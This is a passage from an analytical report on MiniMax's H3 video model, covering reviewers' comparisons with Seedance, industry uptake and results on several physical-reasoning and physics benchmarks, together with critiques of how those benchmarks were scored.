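| 虎嗅网 | 3 shared | Seedance 2.5, 720p | Not given |
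| 雷峰网, July | 1 | Seedance | "Very high" success rate, no number |
| 锦缎 | 2 scenes | Seedance 2.0, for text | One scene worked the first time |
| 智东西 | 2 | None | Not given |
| 雷峰网, September | 1 | Seedance 2.0 Fast | One per model |
| Atlas Cloud | 10 | Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5 | One per model |
| PixVerse | 3 | Seedance 2.0, 720p | H3 clips chosen by MiniMax |

The five journalists' articles contain only about ten prompts in total, and the writers knew which model had made each clip when they judged it. The launch-day reviews were also based on early access or a few hours of use. These tests are good for finding faults, because knowing which model made a clip doesn't change whether a camera move is missing. They are much weaker evidence of how often H3 makes mistakes or which model is better overall.

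Nearly all of the side-by-side tests compared H3 with Seedance. Independent reviewers seem to have published few detailed comparisons with Kling 3.0, Veo 3.1 or Gemini Omni Flash, so the voting results remain the better guide for those models. Atlas Cloud's ten-prompt test includes Wan 3.0, but viewers have to judge the clips themselves.

### What the industry did with H3

黄 and 樊 report that in mid-July, before the launch, MiniMax's sales staff asked several companies whether they would buy access to H3. The companies consistently answered that it would struggle to compete as a closed model. They cited a gap in quality, as well as Seedance's reliable results, its reputation and its presence in many apps, including ByteDance's own. According to the article's source, MiniMax hadn't yet decided to release the weights.

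By September, H3 had attracted many developers but hadn't replaced Seedance. Almost every app offering a choice of video models still displayed Seedance most prominently, and users kept using it for complex work. This fits the reviewers' findings on camera instructions and physical action, but it isn't fully independent confirmation because Huang wrote the August comparison and co-wrote the September article.

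Habit and reliability could also explain the preference. 黄 and 樊 write that when Seedance 2.0 came out, it could produce in one attempt the kind of clip that used to take ten. Needing fewer attempts can matter more to a producer than the price per second.

Some platforms began offering H3 alongside Seedance. On launch night, the video platform LibTV put a promotion for H3 on its home page first. Even ByteDance's apps Jimeng and Xiaoyunque, which had offered only Seedance, added H3, Wan 3.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.1. Companies that had asked how to get access to Seedance 2.0 were now asking which shots justified the cost of Seedance 2.5 and whether they could use other models for the rest.

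The reviews suggest using H3 for title sequences, product shots and scenery, and Seedance for fights, collisions and closely choreographed camera moves. It is less clear whether producers divide the work this way. An app's menu shows only that a model is available, and 黄 and 樊 give no figures for how many clips each model makes.

Professional film crews also need more than a good generator. iQiyi, a large Chinese streaming company, used AI in one of its films mainly for the opening and closing sequences, background extras and dangerous explosion shots. As the number of shots and people grew, the production depended increasingly on managing files, testing versions and combining footage. 黄 and 樊 report that the team therefore moved from other video tools to iQiyi's own platform.

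In July, 雷峰网 argued that because H3's weights are open, companies could run the model on their own servers and keep unreleased products, actors' likenesses and scripts private. They could also train it further on their own characters or brand designs. But the companies with the most valuable material often have too much revenue to qualify for H3's standard licence.

Individual developers and creators have used that freedom more visibly. By November, 爱范儿 wrote that the community's experiments had gone far beyond MiniMax's official demonstrations.

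## How well H3 reasons from pictures, video and sound

Voters and reviewers mostly told H3 what to show and judged how well it did so. For *Can MiniMax-H3 Reason About the Physical World?* (September 2026), Haoyu Zhao and colleagues at the National University of Singapore, Fudan University and Tencent instead left the key fact out of each prompt. H3 had to infer it from the attached files and show the answer in its video.

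In one example, three cups of different materials stand on a table, and a recording contains the sound of one hitting the floor. The prompt doesn't identify the cup. If the sound is breaking glass, the video should show the glass cup falling, and even a realistic video of the metal one falling counts as a failure.

### The four tasks

The cups are an example of the sound task, which pairs a still picture with a recording. Each picture shows several things that could make a noise, such as animals, instruments, tools or appliances.

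In the second task, H3 gets pictures of one scene from different positions. In one case, the pictures are the first and last frames of a job, taken by cameras on a robot's two wrists. H3 has to generate a split-screen video in which the robot puts a measuring cup and a wooden spoon on a tray. This prompt gives H3 more information than the one about the cups, because it describes the job and the pictures show how it ends. H3 has to infer the movement in between and how it looks from each wrist.

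The third task is to continue a video sensibly. In the researchers' example, a ball rolls into the road. A child may be running after it, so an approaching car should stop before any child is visible, even though the prompt doesn't mention stopping.

The fourth task combines a video with sound. In some cases, H3 has to continue the video to fit a noise. In others, a voice describes how something should be, and H3 has to find what in the video conflicts with the description. For example, if the voice said a cup should be empty and the video showed a full one, H3 would have to find the conflict without the written prompt pointing to the cup.

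The researchers took some material from existing collections of robot recordings, videos and sounds, and generated other material with AI. Language models drafted the prompts. Experts then revised them over ten rounds of review, checking that the text alone didn't reveal the answer and that the files contained enough evidence to find it. Three experts separately judged each of H3's videos and then cross-checked their verdicts. Any video that met the requirement passed, whatever else it showed.

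### H3's results

H3 succeeded in 217 of 517 cases, or 41.97 percent.

| Task | Cases | Success rate | Best category | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several views | 200 | 43.5% | Threading, 6 of 8 | Cleaning, 9 of 27 |
| Picture and sound | 146 | 27.4% | Nature sounds, 12 of 22 | Machinery, 6 of 34 |
| Continuing a video | 100 | 56.0% | Traffic, 9 of 9 | Puzzles, 1 of 6 |
| Video and sound | 71 | 47.9% | Activities, 8 of 14 | Animals, 3 of 10 |

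The perfect score for traffic is limited evidence of skill because it covers only nine scenes. A model that handled 70 percent of such scenes correctly would still pass all nine about one time in 25. The 16.7 percent for puzzles rests on even fewer cases. The evidence for H3's weakness with machinery, where it scored 17.6 percent, is stronger. H3 did almost as badly with alarms (6 of 26) and with objects touching or striking each other (7 of 32).

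Zhao and colleagues warn against using the four rates to compare types of input, since the tasks differ in material, prompts and goals. One published prompt for continuing a video forbids new key objects and extra events, which may favour cautious continuations. A continuation in which a car only slows down could pass the test, whereas the sound task requires a specific event.

### How the videos failed

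The researchers describe four types of failure but don't say how common each is. In the first, H3 showed a plausible event but linked the evidence to the wrong thing, for example by confusing a cat with a dog or one cleaning appliance with another.

In the second type, the right objects appeared but the event didn't happen. Given the sound of typing or a can opening, the model generated a suitable scene without the action.

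The third type was broken physics. Skateboards and rolling objects moved in impossible ways, and puzzles and a Rubik's Cube changed shape or jumped to arrangements no valid move could produce.

In the last type, things changed for no reason when H3 continued a video. For example, an object was no longer in the state it had been in moments before. Users can't combine a reference video with a first frame, which may contribute to this.

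### Misunderstanding or poor drawing?

A wrong video doesn't reveal whether H3 misunderstood the evidence or understood it and drew the event badly. Suppose H3 understands the sound in a share u of cases and otherwise guesses among k equally likely objects. If it then draws the chosen event properly with probability d, its success rate is

d · (u + (1 − u) / k)

If each case had three possible objects, H3 would score 27.4 percent if it ignored every sound, guessed the object, and drew the event properly 82 percent of the time. It would get the same score if it understood 40 percent of the sounds, guessed on the rest, and drew the event properly 46 percent of the time. The researchers don't report how many possible answers each case had, so readers can't calculate how well guessing would do.

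Changing the sound while keeping the picture the same would help separate these explanations. If H3 shows the same cup falling whether the recording is of breaking glass or clanging metal, it isn't using the recording. Zhao and colleagues suggest this test, and another that removes one input at a time, but report neither. They also tested no other model, so their study can't show whether 41.97 percent is good or bad for a current system.

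The researchers also don't say whether they used H3-Context-IR, which resolution and clip length they chose, or how many attempts H3 had at each case. Whether they used H3-Context-IR matters most for sound. Without it, the recording reaches H3-Base only as a compressed waveform, and these prompts deliberately don't describe the recording. H3-Context-IR might have identified the glass cup and put its fall in the script, so that H3-Base only had to draw it. If the researchers ran the downloaded weights alone, their sound result is weak evidence about MiniMax's full service.

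### Pairs of scenes with opposite outcomes

In *GeoFlip Preview*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of scenes that differ in one visible detail, which reverses the outcome. They gave H3 a picture of each scene with the same prompt. In one pair, a chair stands firmly when its legs are wide apart but should tip over when they are closer together. H3 kept the chair upright both times, so it would have passed a test that used only the stable chair.

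H3 showed the correct event 23.06 percent of the time, averaged across tasks and outcomes. That put it fourth of 16 models, behind Alibaba's older Wan 2.2 at 27.98 percent. The test didn't include Seedance or Gemini Omni Flash.

These scores are lower than the models would get by ignoring the pictures. On a task with two outcomes, a model that always clearly drew the same one would score 50 percent. The researchers count unclear events as wrong, so the models must often have failed to show either outcome recognisably. Poor drawing therefore seems to be a large part of the problem, at least for these simulated scenes.

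H3 ranked second overall because the final ranking also counts whether objects stay intact and how closely the frames match the simulation.

### Measuring the physics

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, measured motion directly. They gave eight models a starting picture and a prompt for each of 40 experiments, with four attempts at each. Software then tracked the objects in the videos. In one experiment, two pendulums of different lengths swing side by side. The square of a pendulum's swing time, T, should be proportional to its length, L, so the error is

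e = |(T₁/T₂)² / (L₁/L₂) − 1|

and the score for this measurement is 1 / (1 + e/0.2). If one pendulum is four times as long as the other, it should take twice as long to swing. A video in which both take the same time has an error of 0.75 and scores only 0.21 out of 1.

A language model also gives each video a score, C, for whether the required objects and events are visible. With P as the physics score out of 100, the total is

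0.15 · C + 0.85 · P

but P counts as zero if C is below 80.

H3 averaged 54.89, close behind Seedance 2.5 at 57.76 and well ahead of Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super, third at 42.46. On the 15 easiest tasks, H3 averaged about 83 and Seedance 74. On the ten hardest, Seedance led by 37.76 to 19.87, but most of that gap comes from three experiments with melting ice:

| Tasks | H3 | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
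| Ice melting in water | 0 | 95.61 |
| Ice with a stone inside | 0 | 15.00 |
| Freshwater ice in salt water | 0 | 46.87 |
| Average of the other seven hard tasks | 28.4 | 31.5 |
| Average of all 37 other tasks | 59.3 | 58.2 |

Without the ice test, H3 would have come out slightly ahead. Its zeros are also ambiguous, like those SuperCLUE gave for blocked requests. Under the scoring formula, a total of zero means C was zero for all four videos, so H3 failed the visibility check regardless of what the physics measurements would have shown. Its videos may not have shown the ice melting as the prompt required.

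The scoring is also too imprecise for a three-point gap to be reliable. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of videos, their physics scores matched a person's ranking 52 percent of the time, counting ties. Two people agreed with each other 57 percent of the time.

H3 scored only 25.84 on the free-fall task, mainly because the object's fall didn't speed up as gravity requires. All of its videos passed the visibility check, and no model scored above 35. Viewers may not notice such errors. In the comparison for *Kandinsky 6.0 Video*, people found H3's motion significantly more realistic than Kandinsky's.

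A related reference video can help H3 with physics. For *World Embedding Benchmark* (2026), researchers searched a video library for a clip related to each prompt and gave it to H3. The best search method raised H3's average on PhyGenBench, another physics test, to 0.66 out of 1.

### When someone else works out the answer

*Sci-VBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested scientific knowledge with text prompts alone. The prompts, on subjects from chemistry to economics, describe the start of a process but not what happens next. The researchers used H3's open weights to generate 15-second videos at 768p. They entered the prompts unchanged, so H3-Context-IR did not affect the results. Experts rated videos for 150 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5.

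H3 scored 3.64 for picture quality, almost as high as Gemini Omni Flash's 3.76. It scored 1.54 for scientific correctness, not far above the minimum, while Gemini scored 3.06 and Seedance 2.0 scored 2.68. H3 was still the best of the eight open models, and none of the others scored above 1.21.

Some of this gap may come from the prompts. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite them in more concrete terms for two other open models. With the rewritten prompts, one of these, Tencent's HunyuanVideo-1.5, improved its automatic score for scientific correctness by 52 percent, to 2.20. It had scored lower than H3 on the original prompts, where H3 scored 1.63. The researchers didn't try rewritten prompts with H3, but H3-Context-IR does similar work and could plausibly bring a similar gain. Even then, H3 would probably remain well behind Gemini, which scored 3.34.

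H3 did much better in the OmniVBench test by Li and colleagues at Tencent, who did use H3-Context-IR. Their prompts also left out information, such as the pattern on an object or the path of a camera. H3 scored 72.41 out of 100 over 813 cases, level with Seedance 2.5 (72.68) and ahead of Gemini Omni (70.76). However, most of the missing information was visible in the reference files, so H3 had to find and copy it. To work out which cup fell, or what a chemical reaction will do, H3 must also draw a conclusion from what it finds.

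### Voices, movements and music

*ORAV* (2026) compares H3 with four rivals on 380 tasks that each combine 2 to 10 reference files. One task might take a person from a picture, a dance from a video and a voice from a recording. An AI judge compared the systems' videos in pairs, and agreed with people in 86 percent of the comparisons where neither called a tie. H3 ran at 768p and the others at 720p.

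The table gives each system's expected chance of beating a randomly chosen rival, in percent, on tasks that include each kind of reference:

| Reference | H3 | Seedance 2.5 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 54.0 | 68.4 | 62.7 |
| Speech | 73.6 | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| Camera movement | 65.9 | 65.4 | 64.9 |
| Motion | 42.4 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Music | 39.9 | 76.6 | 51.0 |

H3 came third overall, ahead of Wan 3.0 (35.0) and Kling's Omni model (29.9). It was strongest on tasks that only involved giving a person a supplied voice, where it had a 77.8 percent chance of winning, compared with 58.3 percent for Seedance 2.5. When tasks also included a movement, H3's chance fell to 53.6 percent and Seedance's rose to 73.4 percent. In OmniVBench, H3's lowest score was for motion.

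H3 can copy a voice from a recording well, although it did poorly when Zhao and colleagues used sounds as clues, because copying a voice doesn't require it to recognise what made the sound. Its voices resembled the recordings more closely than those of either Seedance model. A close match doesn't guarantee the right words, though, and automatic transcripts of H3's speech had an error rate of 18 percent, compared with under 6 percent for Seedance 2.5.
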